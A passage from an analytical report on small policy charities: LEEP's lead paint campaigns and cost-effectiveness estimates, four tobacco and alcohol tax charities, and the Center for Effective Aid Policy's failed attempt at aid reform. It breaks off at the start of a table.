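Even with 43 people, LEEP has only about one for each country, so officials, local groups and manufacturers still do most of the work. But LEEP is not evidence that a very small team can see a policy through. It needed programme managers, industry specialists and researchers to help dozens of governments draft and enforce rules and hundreds of factories change their recipes, although two people were enough to get a promise from one regulator. Some of the team's growth also reflects new work on lead in spices, eyeliners and plastic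 dishes.

Generalists continued to do well at LEEP as it grew. Donaldson, who joined as its third director, had also been through the Charity Entrepreneurship programme and was finishing a doctorate on volcanoes.

LEEP's money came first from individuals, who covered half of the second year's budget, and then from foundations. Schmidt Futures gave $800,000 over two years, the FTX Future Fund gave $400,000, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $150,000. In September 2024 the US government's aid agency, USAID, awarded LEEP $5 million for work in 33 countries. Only $1.3 million had arrived by the following April, and LEEP assumed the rest would never come. It carried on without much disruption because other donors had given money it could use as it liked.

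LEEP received $13.3 million in 2025 and ended the year with about $17 million, most of it set aside for particular programmes. It tries to raise three years of funding for each country before making promises there. Officials who agree to an enforcement plan need to know that the charity offering to pay for the tests will still exist when inspections begin.

### What a year of healthy life costs

LEEP's first estimate for Malawi, in 2021, was $12 per "DALY-equivalent" averted, a unit that combines health and earnings by counting 2.8 years of income as one year of healthy life. LEEP soon raised the estimate to $14, mainly because the World Bank had increased its figure for Malawi's income per person. The same lost earnings therefore equaled fewer years of income.

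The later version, in LEEP's *How Cost-Effective Is LEEP's Malawi Program?*, assumes that LEEP would spend $80,000 a year for five years ($400,000) and the government $75,000 a year for eight years ($600,000). It counts only half of the government's spending, on the view that the money would otherwise have gone to something less useful. Discounting future spending brings the total to about $590,000. The estimated benefit over twenty years is 43,000 DALY-equivalents, 8,000 from health and 35,000 from income, so the cost is just under $14 per DALY-equivalent.

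To estimate the benefits, the analysts started from the 3.4 million children in Malawi with lead poisoning, or about 190,000 new cases a year. They assumed that paint caused 20% of these, or about 38,000. They then compared enforcement starting after one year with enforcement starting after nine. They assumed that compliance would be 25% in the first year of enforcement, 50% in the second and 100% by the fifteenth. Because they assumed that families repaint a house only once in fifty years, most of the gain comes from newly painted homes. They discounted benefits by 4% a year, so a benefit that arrives after twenty years, the average delay in their estimate, counts for less than half as much as an immediate one.

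The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, as LEEP showed by varying them one at a time.

| Assumption | Main estimate | Alternative | Cost per DALY-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 20% | 5% | $48 |
| | | 35% | $7 |
| Years by which LEEP brings enforcement forward | 8 | 4 | $21 |
| | | 12 | $12 |
| Compliance in the second year | 50% | 25% | $17 |
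| Annual discount rate | 4% | 7.5% | $34 |

LEEP's cost estimate depends most on paint's share of lead exposure, for which LEEP had very little evidence. It found an American estimate of 70% and lowered it to 20% for Malawi. *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries*, a Rethink Priorities report commissioned by the charity evaluator GiveWell, attributes about 7.5% of lead's economic burden in these countries to paint, with a range of 2% to 15%. One reason to distrust the American figure is that lead concentrations in American homes were once 6 to 12 times higher than in homes recently studied in some poorer countries. If 7.5% were right for Malawi, LEEP's estimate would rise from $14 to between $30 and $40.

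LEEP also asked an outside reviewer to check the health part of its 2021 model. The reviewer's separate calculation came within a factor of two of LEEP's, but the reviewer later warned that the two sets of figures might not be comparable. Health accounts for only a fifth of the benefit. The rest depends on how much lead lowers children's intelligence and how much this lowers their earnings as adults. For this, LEEP relied on one study of poorer countries and halved the study's estimate to be cautious.

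LEEP (2024) used a new model to estimate that its first 13 programmes would cost $4.49 per DALY-equivalent averted, with a 90% range of $0.78 to $12.93. They would avert about 900,000 DALY-equivalents by 2100 and cost charities and governments about $4 million. (LEEP's 2024 review gives 9.6 million DALYs for the same model, which must be a mistake, because at $4.49 each they would cost $43 million.) The fall from $14 to under $5 does not show that LEEP had become three times as efficient, because the newer model covers larger countries and a longer period, and its analysts estimated how much living with lead paint raises the lead in a child's blood instead of assigning paint a share of all lead exposure.

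In this model, 46.6 million children avoid lead paint at home, so the average benefit is about a week of healthy life per child after discounting. Such a small average is plausible, but no survey of paint shops could confirm it. LEEP described the model as "mostly predictive" because most of the 13 countries had not yet begun to enforce a rule. In February 2026, LEEP promised to publish a new estimate covering all its work later that year, but it had not announced one by late October.

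LEEP directly measures only the lead in cans of paint. It multiplies the results by approximate market shares to estimate how much lead paint people buy. It models everything after that, including the number of painted homes, the children living in them, their blood lead and their future earnings. LEEP expects its work in Pakistan to protect 7.5 million children. That figure is also modelled, and the analysts assumed that LEEP had brought the change forward by five years. If it was two years, the figure would fall to roughly three million.

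The estimates can still help funders decide whether to support the work. LEEP calculates, by converting a GiveWell analysis, that giving cash to poor households costs $746 per DALY-equivalent. Even if LEEP's $4.49 figure were too low by a factor of ten, paint programmes would still look more than ten times as cost-effective. No comparable estimate exists for a frontier AI law, because nobody has measured the harm it would prevent.

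### Who else was working on lead paint

Governments were banning lead paint before LEEP arrived. The UN Environment Programme and the WHO run the Lead Paint Alliance, formerly the Global Alliance to Eliminate Lead Paint, which promotes national laws. The international paint industry's association is a formal contributor to the alliance, according to the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, says it helped develop a model law that governments can adapt. A WHO official, Lesley Onyon, told The Hippocratic Post that more than 84 countries had binding controls. The seven regulations that LEEP supported are a small addition to this total, and LEEP could start from a 90 ppm limit that the world's health agencies already backed.

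But adopting a law has often changed little. A review by LEEP of its own studies and those of IPEN, an international network of environmental groups, found household lead paint on sale in 70 of 73 LMICs. The case for LEEP's impact is therefore stronger where there is evidence that the paint itself changed. Pakistan had a legal limit for four years before the first study, and most brands in that study broke it. Twenty brands then removed the lead after LEEP offered them help. However, IPEN and a Pakistani institute had also carried out a paint study there, with feedback from the PSQCA. Three of the largest brands were already lead-free in 2021, so others might have followed without LEEP, but later.

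In Nigeria, a local environmental group, SRADev Nigeria, did the advocacy. LEEP gave it a grant in July 2023 to press the government for a lead paint rule and to work with manufacturers. SRADev held meetings and a workshop, and the regulation became enforceable in March 2024. Both organisations can claim some of the credit, but they cannot each claim all of it. LEEP's grant brought the law forward by a year at most if SRADev would have found the money elsewhere within a year, but it may have been decisive if no one else would have paid. LEEP has since given many more small grants, including over 40 across 32 countries in 2025, and the same uncertainty applies to each.

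Outside assessments are favourable but limited. LEEP reports that Founders Pledge recommends it to donors and has estimated a cost of $1.66 for each child whose exposure it prevents. Rethink Priorities' earlier *Global lead exposure report* concludes that existing and new nonprofits working on lead could productively use another $5 million to $10 million a year, but this is a judgement about the whole field. The benefits of faster regulation are highly uncertain. Rethink Priorities later estimated that doubling the speed at which LMICs ban lead paint would avert between 150,000 and 5.9 million DALYs over a century, a roughly fortyfold range. Coefficient Giving has funded LEEP and interviewed its director, which suggests confidence but is not an evaluation. GiveWell's *Pure Earth* assesses a grant to a different charity, whose past work on lead mostly concerned battery recycling. GiveWell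 relied mainly on the proposed activities and how promising the problem seemed, and did not review Pure Earth's record in depth.

Credit will be harder to divide as the field grows. Rethink Priorities once estimated that nonprofits spent $6 million to $10 million a year on lead exposure in all LMICs. LEEP alone now spends nearly $5 million. In 2026 Pure Earth won a large grant to help governments in more than 20 countries, according to LEAD Action News' *PLF Update on Progress, Partnerships, and the Path Ahead* (2026). LEEP assumed that Malawi would have waited eight more years without it, partly because it knew of no one else working on the problem there. That assumption would be much harder to defend in a country where Pure Earth, IPEN and a UN agency are all active.

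## Tobacco and alcohol taxes: charities facing an organised industry

Charity Entrepreneurship has also launched four charities that asked governments to raise taxes on tobacco or alcohol. Their requests were about as narrow as LEEP's, and most started with similar funding. Two closed within about eighteen months, one joined a much larger programme, and the fourth last reported on its work in 2025.

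### Why a good tax is hard to win

The evidence for the tax is strong. *Open Philanthropy Shallow Investigation: Tobacco Control* (Kissel, 2022) cites a review which found that when cigarette prices rise by 10% in poorer countries, people buy about 5% fewer. Roughly half of the immediate fall comes from people who quit, and the rest from people who smoke less. Government revenue also rises. For example, if a $1.00 pack includes 40 cents of tax, about the average share in low-income countries, and adding 10 cents of tax cuts sales from 100 packs to 95, revenue rises from $40.00 to $47.50. The Center for Global Development reports an international task force's projection that higher taxes on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks could raise $3.7 trillion in five years and save 50 million lives over 50 years.

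In *Tobacco Taxation*, an early research profile, staff at the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship found far weaker evidence that campaigns for a tobacco tax succeed in poorer countries than that the tax works once a government adopts it. They also worried that a charity might have to out-lobby the tobacco companies and could spend a great deal without changing any law.

Paint manufacturers could remove the lead and keep their customers, but cigarette companies have no such option because the tax is meant to make people buy fewer cigarettes. Some smokers will also object. When Good Policies, the first of the four charities, announced its launch, a reader replied that taxing people for something they enjoy is more coercive than most charity work, an argument nobody makes about lead in paint. The founder answered that most smokers want to quit. Kissel was less sure of this, and found that in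 most countries with data, fewer than 10% of smokers planned to quit within a month.

Tobacco companies have plenty of money to resist tax rises. They keep roughly 30% of their sales as profit, according to Kissel, and in 2020 they spent $28 million on lobbying the US federal government. When a tax rise is coming, they can ship extra stock beforehand, discount the brands that poorer smokers buy, or press for a form of tax that suits them.

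Tobacco companies can also get taxes weakened later. According to a history of Ukrainian tobacco taxes by the Policy Entrepreneurship Network, the second of the charities, the tax on unfiltered cigarettes fell to 10% of their price within two years of privatisation in 1993. The government raised the tax four times between 2005 and 2008, but prices did not keep up with inflation, and sales grew by 17% in 2008. Advocacy Center LIFE's *Ukraine 2025 TII Index* (2026) reports that companies more recently lobbied for lower rates on heated tobacco, and that its tax has risen more slowly than the tax on cigarettes.

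Health ministries usually support these taxes, but finance ministries decide on them. Good Policies' founder explained in *Tackling the largest cause of death worldwide* that finance officials had often heard the health arguments and were worried about jobs, inflation, investment and the loss of a large taxpayer. Answering these concerns takes an economic model of that country, which few local charities can build. The few economic think tanks in a small country may be little help, since many have worked for tobacco companies.

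### Good Policies and the Policy Entrepreneurship Network

Good Policies began in 2019 with a grant of $20,000 and one founder, Caleb Parikh. It chose Mongolia for its pilot because many people there smoke, no large donor treated the country as a priority and, as far as Parikh knew, nobody was campaigning for higher tobacco taxes. Its local partner was the National Cancer Council of Mongolia. Parikh advertised for a co-founder, ideally someone who had lobbied governments.

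The Policy Entrepreneurship Network (PEN) came from the same incubator cohort and was founded by Joel Burke and Michał Trzęsimiech. Burke left in November 2019 and soon joined Parikh as co-founder of Good Policies, where he led a second campaign in Armenia. The incubator's account of PEN and Parikh's account of Good Policies therefore both include Burke's work in Armenia. PEN said its starting grant was $50,000, while Charity Entrepreneurship's *Policy Entrepreneurship Network* lists it as $25,000. The difference probably comes from Burke's departure, which PEN said had halved its budget.

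In Mongolia, Parikh met civil society groups in December 2019 and began talks with a committee of the Mongolian People's Party, hoping to get tobacco control into the party's manifesto for the June 2020 election. In Armenia, the health ministry was supportive and the finance ministry sceptical, although Good Policies thought a budget shortfall might change the finance ministry's mind. The charity got no further with either government.

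Parikh and Burke also saw tobacco as an uncontroversial way to get to know officials and learn how policy works, and they planned to use that experience later on other subjects, including AI safety. Good Policies closed before they could test this plan.

PEN spent its first two months interviewing tobacco control experts, who advised it to join people already working in a country instead of starting from scratch. In Kyiv it found Advocacy Center LIFE, a Ukrainian group defending a 2018 law that raised cigarette taxes by 20% a year until 2025. Seven such rises would multiply the tax by about 3.6 before inflation. LIFE asked for a website showing the costs of smoking, which PEN built and LIFE presented at a press conference in July 2020. The site may have helped LIFE make its case, but PEN could not take credit for the law, which was already a year old when PEN started.

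### Why they closed

Good Policies closed in mid-2020. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Good Policies* attributes the closure to the pandemic, which made work in Mongolia impossible, and to trouble finding a co-founder and raising more money. PEN closed at the end of that year for much the same reasons. Its founders' partnership had failed, it could not raise the money to grow, and the pandemic had drawn attention away from diseases like cancer. PEN had itself put tobacco aside in March to run a social media campaign for social distancing, which reached over a million people a month at its peak for less than $500.

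The co-founder problem had little to do with tobacco. Three people from one cohort were trying to form two teams around the same idea, so one was bound to be left without a partner. The pandemic was also bad luck, but it does not fully explain the closures, since LEEP won over Malawi's regulator during it, doing much of the work by phone.

The lack of money is harder to separate from the difficulty of the request. Parikh and Burke asked donors for $200,000 for 2020, and Good Policies said it would probably stop serious work if it raised less than $100,000. An experienced organisation told Open Philanthropy that a tobacco campaign in a new country cost about $1 million a year and took at least three years. A donor who knew this could reasonably doubt that $200,000 would be enough. Tax campaigners also have nothing as quick and cheap as a paint study to show donors while they wait for a budget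 or an election.

Neither charity lasted long enough for a finance ministry to reject a detailed proposal, so the closures are weak evidence of whether Mongolia or Armenia could have been persuaded. They also shouldn't be counted as two independent failures, because the charities came from the same cohort, had a founder in common and operated during the same pandemic. Burke still thought afterwards that tobacco and alcohol taxes were promising, but warned that industry would oppose them and that advocates would need to win over finance ministries as well as health ministries.

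### Concentric Policies in Liberia and Guinea-Bissau

Concentric Policies had a better chance to test the idea. Sam Emerman and J.T. Stanley founded it in 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, with a $93,000 grant. They worked on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks in small countries that large funders had passed over. Within a few months, they had met with four health ministries.

In both of its main countries, it found taxes that were law but were not enforced, as LEEP's founders had found with Malawi's paint standards. Guinea-Bissau had passed large increases in 2022 and never put them into effect. Liberia's finance ministry reported $6,000 in tobacco excise from imports in 2023, down from a peak of more than $3 million in 2013. A higher rate would have made little difference there, because hardly anyone was paying the existing one.

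Concentric spent about $80,000 in its first year and signed agreements with the health ministries of both countries, according to its *Marginal Funding for The Single Best Health Policy in the World*. It also arranged for World Health Organization economists to help Liberia's finance ministry with tax models, and the finance minister asked for an agreement on health taxes. These were intermediate results. For the second year, the two founders planned to go well beyond tax rates, working on a new tobacco law and tax collection in Guinea-Bissau, and on cigarette packaging and tax enforcement in Liberia.

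In 2024 Liberia's government considered an executive order to cut alcohol and tobacco taxes, but the order did not go ahead. Concentric's clearest claim of success is that it helped stop this order. In a collection of updates that AIM published in 2025, Concentric estimated that the alcohol part of this result had cost $192 per DALY averted. But in March 2025 the Liberia Revenue Authority announced that a new law would cut excise on beer, wine and other alcoholic drinks from 1 April, as Smart News Liberia's *LRA to Enforce Amended Tax Laws April 1* (2025) also reported. Unless the order would have cut rates further than the law did, the benefit for alcohol lasted fifteen months at most.

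A year later Liberia reversed course. An act approved in March 2026 raised the tax on beer to $1.00 a litre and the tax on unmanufactured tobacco to $25 a kilogram, according to the tax news site RegFollower. From 2027, rates on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks will rise automatically with inflation and economic growth. This is close to what Concentric had wanted. The Liberia Revenue Authority's *Important Revenue Notice* does not mention the charity, but tax authorities rarely credit lobbyists, so the omission is only weak evidence against its influence.

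The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a more obvious influence. The preamble to the Government of Liberia's *Tax Amendment Act of 2024* (2024), which raised the general sales tax, cites an IMF loan that required tax reforms. Concentric had already claimed a fairly low share of the credit for its first year because of the IMF's role. In May 2026, Liberia was still holding consultations, funded by the World Health Organization, on tobacco rules other than tax, according to the Ministry of Health's *MoH Concludes National Consultations on WHO Tobacco Control Treaty* (2026). Concentric has announced neither a closure nor any results since its 2025 update, so its current status is unclear.

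### Alcohol taxes in Sri Lanka

The Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions (CAPS) started in 2021 with $63,000 and asked Sri Lanka's government for higher alcohol taxes. It soon joined RESET Alcohol, a $15 million programme in six countries funded on GiveWell's recommendation. Pubudu Sumanasekara of CAPS became the programme's director for Sri Lanka, and CAPS and its partners secured about $800,000 a year for two and a half years. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions* calls the first grant crucial to Sri Lanka's selection for the programme, and estimates that a campaign like this needs at least $750,000 to get going.

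Much of that money goes to local advocates. Governments had told CAPS that they could not begin work on alcohol taxes unless civil society was ready to support it. The campaign in Sri Lanka was larger than two foreign founders could have organised. RESET Alcohol worked with 285 local organisations, which sent more than 1,000 requests and proposals to members of parliament, according to a presentation by De Seram, who runs the country's Alcohol and Drug Information Centre (ADIC).

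Sri Lanka raised alcohol taxes by 20% in January 2023 and by another 20% in July, according to Movendi International's *Sri Lanka raises alcohol tax to reduce alcohol costs, increase government revenue* (2023) and a related article. ADIC's *Alcohol taxation trends in Sri Lanka* (2026) reports that sales fell by a further 430,000 litres of pure alcohol while revenue rose by a further 42 billion rupees. These results are what the evidence on health taxes would predict.

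The work of CAPS and its partners may have made the tax increases easier to accept or to keep, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. *The journey towards Sri Lanka's transformative alcohol tax reforms* (2025), from the campaign group Movendi International, gives much of the credit to civil society and RESET Alcohol. But the country was in an economic crisis, and Movendi International itself wrote in 2023 that the July increase was expected to help cover the budget deficit. The government also raised cigarette taxes by the same 20% both times, although CAPS was campaigning on alcohol, which suggests that the government was looking for revenue from any available source. In August 2023, after both increases, CAPS and its partners were still finishing their economic case for the tax and helping to set up a coordinating group inside the government.

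Sumanasekara was still speaking on alcohol taxes at a RESET Alcohol event in April 2024, according to Movendi International's *Sri Lanka community of experts calls for better alcohol taxation* (2024). CAPS has published no results of its own since 2023 and seems to continue mainly as part of the larger programme.

### Projected costs and actual taxes

| Charity | Starting grant | Projected cost per DALY averted | What happened to the tax | Status in 2026 |
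|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Policies | $20,000 | $40–49 | No increase that it claimed in Mongolia or Armenia | Closed mid-2020 |
| PEN | $50,000, or $25,000 after a founder left | – | Ukraine's 20% annual rises became law in 2018, before PEN existed | Closed end of 2020 |
| Concentric Policies | $93,000 | $18–51 | Liberia cut alcohol excise in 2025, then raised alcohol and tobacco excise in 2026 | Unclear; last update in 2025 |
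| CAPS | $63,000 | $128 | Sri Lanka raised alcohol tax by 20% twice in 2023 | Part of RESET Alcohol |

The cost figures are projections, not measured results. Good Policies assumed that spending roughly $100,000 would give it a 5% chance of raising tobacco taxes by 20% one year earlier than would otherwise have happened. Readers of its model thought even 5% might be optimistic on that budget. If the campaign had needed the $3 million that Open Philanthropy heard about, the cost would have been over $1,200 per DALY. CAPS's projection of 25,700 DALYs at $128 each implies spending of $3.3 million, about fifty times its starting grant.

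The size of the country matters just as much. Kissel assumed a $3 million campaign with a 10% chance of bringing forward a 10% price rise by three years. Using Open Philanthropy's valuation of a DALY, the estimated returns imply a cost of about $30 per DALY averted in Indonesia and $17,000 in Suriname. A new charity is least likely to duplicate a large funder's work in small countries, but these also have the fewest smokers, and nobody knows whether campaigns there are much cheaper. Kissel also suspected that the easiest campaigns had already been won.

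Charity Entrepreneurship still thinks the idea is worth trying. It expects the sugary drinks campaign it offered founders in 2026 to cost an average of $185 per DALY across ten countries, with a range of $32 to $513. Its report *Reducing Diet-Related Disease through Taxes on Sugary Drinks* also cites another research group's estimate of $2.91, about a sixtieth of its own average. The report warns founders that progress is "often slow and uncertain", and treats lobbying experience as helpful but not required.

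### Whether the biggest funder changed policy

These projections all depend on how often campaigns succeed. Good Policies assumed 5% and Kissel 10%, while Charity Entrepreneurship estimated 27%, which Concentric also used. In a discussion of Kissel's report, a researcher who had studied the question at GiveWell pointed out that the 27% seemed to be the share of countries that adopted tobacco policies over a decade while Bloomberg Philanthropies' partners or the World Bank worked there. That figure did not exclude countries that would have adopted the policies anyway.

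That allowance could be large. At least 133 countries have introduced or raised a health tax since 2017, according to Devex's *Sin taxes rise, but are they hitting health goals*. A charity that lobbied in a randomly chosen country for several years would often see some health tax go up, even if its lobbying had no effect.

Bloomberg Philanthropies has spent about $1 billion on tobacco control in ten years and says that this has saved nearly 35 million lives. The GiveWell researcher found no evidence that countries where Bloomberg did more work changed their laws more than countries where it did less. One might expect such a difference if its money changed policy.

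The researcher was right not to conclude that the money had been wasted. Bloomberg also pays for global work that helps every country, and a government may copy a law that Bloomberg's partners won in a neighbouring country. Both would raise the rate of change in the comparison group and hide a real effect. Bloomberg also concentrates on countries with many smokers, where the industry may fight hardest, and the researcher had no data from before the programme with which to correct for this. If such a comparison cannot detect the effect of $1 billion, it will not detect the effect of Concentric's $80,000.

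The researcher suggested studying individual campaigns in depth instead. Ukraine's seven-year tax plan has been studied this way. The Institute for Global Tobacco Control (2020) credited the plan to an effective campaign by people who understood the country's politics. Weiger (2021) then compared Ukraine with the Philippines, using 36 interviews and 47 documents, and found that campaigners in both had formed partnerships, used political openings and presented the tax more as a health measure than as a source of revenue. Studies like these can trace who persuaded whom, which a comparison of countries cannot. But Bloomberg paid for Weiger's study, and both countries had passed the tax. Campaigners in countries that rejected a tax may have done the same things. As Parikh noted when launching Good Policies, people rarely write up failed campaigns.

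## Foreign aid reform: a charity with too broad an ask

The founders of the Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) wanted rich countries to do more good with each dollar of foreign aid, a broader goal than the specific laws sought by the charities that campaigned for tobacco and alcohol taxes. In about a year and a half, they tried several requests in four countries.

Mathias Bonde, who later turned to work on AI, and Jacob Wood started the Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) through Charity Entrepreneurship in October 2022. Bonde's post-mortem, written after CEAP closed in May 2024, lists a starting grant of $160,000, while Charity Entrepreneurship's profile, *Center for Effective Aid Policy*, lists $170,000. Either sum is well above what LEEP or any of the four tax charities started with, so a small first grant does not explain why CEAP closed.

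### The appeal of a very large budget

In *Why development aid is a really exciting field* (2022), Bonde put rich countries' aid at $178 billion a year and argued hardly anyone was trying to make it more cost-effective. He knew that start-ups hoping to capture "just 1% of the market" usually fail, so he asked readers to think about one small country instead. Denmark spent about $2.7 billion a year, so a charity that persuaded it to move 1% to better programmes would redirect $27 million a year, roughly 170 times CEAP's starting grant.

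Charity Entrepreneurship expected CEAP's work to do 50 to 100 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, even if its opportunities had only a 1–5% chance of success. Ten independent attempts with a 3% chance each would all fail about three times in four. CEAP was therefore likely to achieve nothing even if the incubator's estimates were right, so its closure is only weak evidence that the bet was bad.

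Some readers of Bonde's article were more doubtful. One who had worked in development for about ten years thought Bonde overestimated how easily aid agencies change. For instance, agencies still did not usually give cash in humanitarian emergencies, though researchers had known for some time that it works well in most of them. The person who wrote the incubator's research report on the idea replied that a charity could change aid budgets in the short term, but the changes might last only a few years because each new government tends to rewrite the rules.

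### Four countries in a year and a half

In its launch announcement, the Center for Effective Aid Policy set out three aims for its first year. It would press aid agencies to compare their projects with handing out the money as cash, a practice called cash-benchmarking. It would campaign against aid cuts, or at least try to protect the best programmes from them. It also hoped to bring more people into aid policy. The founders chose not to commit to one country, so they could go wherever an opportunity appeared. They accepted that this would leave them with weaker relationships and less knowledge of any one country's politics.

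Their first opportunity came in Sweden, about a month after they received their funding. The new government was likely to cut aid, though this would require one party to break a campaign promise. The founders spent two hectic weeks on a campaign to get disappointed voters to write to the party. The campaign, which Bonde called "too little, too late", failed to get voters to write, and Sweden cut its aid.

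For some months afterwards, officials and politicians in several countries hardly responded to the founders' efforts. The founders were still learning the field's acronyms and struggled to find partners whose reputation could make up for their own lack of one. Then their contacts began to multiply. In Britain they gave a workshop at the Treasury, thanks to what Bonde called "monumental luck", and sent the political parties suggestions for their manifestos. In Denmark they hosted a debate between members of parliament. By August 2023 CEAP had a team of three and five volunteers.

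The founders got furthest in the Netherlands, where local supporters of effective altruism volunteered and made introductions. Before their first meeting with one Dutch MP, they tested their messages on 400 voters and sorted the answers by party. Cash-benchmarking was popular and cash transfers less so. A sample of 400 gives a rough national picture. But if the voters were spread evenly over ten parties, each group had 40 people and a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the breakdown could show only large differences between parties.

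CEAP also sent Dutch parties recommendations signed by well-known figures such as the writer Rutger Bregman. A little over a year after the charity began, two parties promised in their election programmes to give a larger share of aid to the least developed countries, the United Nations category for the world's poorest states. The Netherlands spent $6.5 billion on aid in 2022, so each percentage point of the budget was about $65 million a year.

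This was CEAP's only intermediate result. Bonde did not name the two parties or estimate how much of the wording was due to CEAP. The far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) then won the November 2023 election. Devex's *Is the Dutch election result bad news for aid?* reports that the PVV's manifesto promised a "complete stop on development aid". A Dutch minister later reminded the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the next government had announced a substantial cut to the aid budget in its programme.

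### Why the meetings led nowhere

CEAP failed despite its access to policymakers. In its best month it had meetings in three countries' parliaments. Almost 300 people attended its largest event, where the Dutch foreign ministry's chief of science gave the keynote. MPs who specialised in development were hard to reach, but Bonde wrote that the founders eventually met the senior people they needed to persuade. Many of these people doubted that an approach built on randomised trials would produce the best aid. Others agreed with CEAP but had little freedom to act, and the plans they made with the founders repeatedly came to nothing.

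Bonde blamed part of this on competition for the money. Much of an aid budget is already committed for several years, and governments reserve another large part for political priorities such as Ukraine or housing refugees. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of aid organisations compete for the rest, and the survivors are those best at winning grants. Bonde asked why an official should listen to CEAP when the head of the World Food Programme was recommending the opposite, and had no good answer. His 2022 description of the field as neglected was also right in a sense, because only a few dozen organisations were arguing for more cost-effective aid, though a great many were arguing for their own share. CEAP was asking officials to take money away from other recipients, whereas no charity lost a grant when Malawi's regulator began testing paint for lead.

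Competition can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped in Sweden, where every aid organisation stood to lose from a cut. It also doesn't explain why politicians who liked CEAP's ideas did so little with them. According to Bonde, left-wing MPs tended to distrust talk of cost-effectiveness. Right-wing MPs were more willing to meet and readily agreed that much aid was wasted, but aid was a low priority for their parties. One told CEAP, "I have to show my party how this will benefit our country". CEAP never found an MP keen enough to help draft a motion.

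Devex's *Did the aid sector really screw up its communications strategy?* describes research by the firm Focaldata, which also found that aid had fallen far down the public's list of concerns. Committed MPs could still make a difference. In 2025 two Dutch members, Daniëlle Hirsch and Ria de Korte, won an amendment that added €22 million a year to one part of the aid budget, according to *Hoe D66 en PRO de ontwikkelingshulp-bezuinigingen van het kabinet-Schoof terugdraaien* in Wynia's Week, an opinion weekly critical of aid. But adding money to a budget line is easier to win support for than moving money from one programme to another.

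CEAP had also hoped that budget cuts would help it, reasoning that a ministry forced to choose between programmes would want to know which worked best. Bonde found that a ministry facing cuts was already struggling to save money without breaking agreements or offending other governments, and was unwilling to consider further criteria.

### A mission instead of a request

Bonde came to think that "improving the cost-effectiveness of aid" was no more an intervention than "improving public health in Africa". A charity still has to decide what to ask for. The founders' main candidate, cash-benchmarking, shows how hard this was.

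To test a nutrition programme that costs $100 per family, the agency also gives some families $100 each and sees which group does better. But aid budgets also pay for observers at Senegal's elections and, in Norway's case, a music festival in Mali, and nobody knows what the equivalent in cash would be. A grant to a UN agency may support a thousand projects. If a ministry applied the test only to projects that suit it, such as health programmes, Bonde feared that money would move from good programmes that could fail the test to poor ones that were exempt from it. Even a clear result may change nothing. By his account, the US aid agency once found that cash beat one of its programmes on every measure, and renewed the programme's funding anyway.

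Ministers also have reasons to avoid the comparison, because they sometimes fund projects for diplomatic purposes they would rather not state. Bonde wrote that, for a minister, cash-benchmarking "doesn't solve any problems, it creates one!"

CEAP could have learned some of this earlier. When it announced its launch, a reader pointed out that Britain's aid department did not use benchmarks, because conditions varied so much between projects and comparable data were hard to collect. CEAP replied that most of the difficulties were probably "very solvable". Bonde later regretted not asking basic questions for fear of looking stupid.

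The request for a larger share of aid for the least developed countries was much more specific. A party can copy it into a manifesto, and anyone can check the percentage afterwards. It was also the only request that produced a result. However, a government that raises this share has to lower the share for middle-income countries. Koch and Oppewal (2025), writing in a Dutch economics journal, point out that aid reduces poverty most effectively in the least developed countries, while work on climate change, biodiversity and pandemics mainly requires investment in middle-income ones.

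A broad mission also requires broad expertise. The founder of a tobacco charity has to become an expert on tobacco control, but Bonde argued that a founder advising a ministry on how to divide its whole aid budget has to know about everything from schooling to democracy-building to be credible. Neither he nor Wood had worked in development. Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty were just as new to lead paint, but after a study of 23 cans of paint they knew something that Malawi's regulator did not. CEAP's founders had no such advantage over the officials they met.

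CEAP's broad mission probably also explains some of the weakness of its briefs and reports, which Bonde considered its clearest failure of execution. He thought they needed much more detail on each government's programmes and far more advice from experts. A team of three covering several countries and subjects can't go very deep into any of them. But better briefs might not have been enough. Bonde had met civil servants in influential jobs who cared a great deal about effectiveness, and even they found it hard to change anything.

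Morale was a separate problem. Bonde left an early aid conference dejected by talk of "holistic" approaches that nobody seemed to be measuring. He admitted that some briefs were poor because he couldn't face reading the reports they required. He also admitted that he met too few Dutch civil servants because he put off writing the emails. About a year in, Wood had his first child, and after his leave he decided to step away. Bonde continued but lost confidence that the work could succeed.

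Low morale may have led to weak material and then to unproductive meetings, or the unproductive meetings may have lowered morale further. Bonde wrote that the failure had too many causes for him to isolate one, and that execution might account for all of it or only "a good deal".

### More time or more experience

CEAP's political adviser in the Netherlands disagreed that the charity had run out of realistic chances. The adviser believed that with more time and better execution, the charity could have got language on cost-effectiveness into the coalition agreement and had the ministry ready to act on it. Bonde acknowledged that five to eight years of sustained effort might have led to a different result, but he did not want to keep taking donors' money for a project he no longer believed in.

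Later events make the adviser's plan look less promising. The coalition that took office was determined to cut aid, and a promise of cost-effectiveness might have protected the best programmes or only given ministers a respectable reason to close others. The promise would also have had little time to work, because the government fell in June 2025. Wynia's Week reports that opponents began trying to reverse its aid cuts almost at once. The incubator's researcher had warned of this kind of instability. Even a short-lived gain could have been worth far more than CEAP spent, since one percentage point of the Dutch budget for a single year is about 400 times CEAP's starting grant.

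Readers of the post-mortem argued about whether experienced founders would have done better. One thought the founders' lack of background stood out among the causes, and believed many suitable people would be glad to try. Another suggested that the incubator give more weight to credentials when starting policy charities. A third replied that credentials might get a founder more meetings without changing their outcomes. Others thought generalists could still do well with narrower requests, or asked whether two people, about $100,000 and a few months of research could ever be enough for this kind of work.

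CEAP's record supports the doubts about credentials in one respect, because its founders got meetings without them. But someone who had managed grants at an aid ministry would probably have known from the start that cash-benchmarking was hard to apply to election observers, and might have made a better request. Bonde thought that having at least one founder who was senior in development would significantly improve the odds of success.

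### Three conditions for another attempt

Bonde remained optimistic about aid projects that meet three conditions: a clear problem, a clear solution, and a credible case that the people involved want the problem solved. His example was water and sanitation in India, where the poorest states lack the staff to spend their existing budgets. The Dutch government, which already wants to do water projects, could send experts to advise them, and local organisations would gain contracts.

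The conditions fit the requests that incubated charities made to governments reasonably well.

| Request | Clear problem | Clear solution | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
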